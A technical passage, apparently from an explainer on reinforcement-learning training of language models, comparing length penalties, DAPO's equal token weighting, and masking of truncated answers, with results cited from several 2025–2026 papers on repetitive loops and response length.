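An answer of 18,432 tokens gets −0.5, and one that reaches the limit gets −1. Adding this length penalty raised the score from 38% to 41%. The score measures mathematical accuracy, not how often the model loops.

DAPO also changes how the loss treats long answers. The standard method averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so a token in a 10,000-token loop counts a tenth as much as a token in a 1,000-token mistake. DAPO gives every token equal weight, which penalises long repetitive answers more heavily.

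*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found that as reinforcement learning progressed on instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, endlessly repetitive responses made up a growing share of those that reached the length limit. Masking reduced that share and kept it low. The paper suggests that punishing cut-off answers had damaged the model's ability to predict the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. This is plausible, since a cut-off answer contains no EOS token, whereas with masking the model learns only from answers that ended. But masking also removes any direct penalty for endless loops, so the drop would be surprising if punishment alone taught a model to stop.

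The best choice depends on the limit. When the limit leaves room for nearly all good answers, an answer that reaches it is more likely to be faulty. In the same paper, masking helped a great deal with a limit of 8,000 tokens, when many of the cut-off answers were unfinished reasoning, but much less at 20,000, when more of them were loops. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), masking also improved training at 8,000 tokens, but in the final stage, at 32,000, punishing overlong answers gave better results and shorter responses.

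A length penalty alone doesn't teach a model where its answer should end. Under DAPO's formula, a response that loops for 10,000 tokens and then stops gets no length penalty. Rewards can also make answers too short. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model rewarded only for its final answers shortened its responses almost to nothing. When its developers also rewarded the reasoning steps, but without a length penalty, responses grew without limit. Length stayed stable only when they used both the reasoning rewards and the length penalty.
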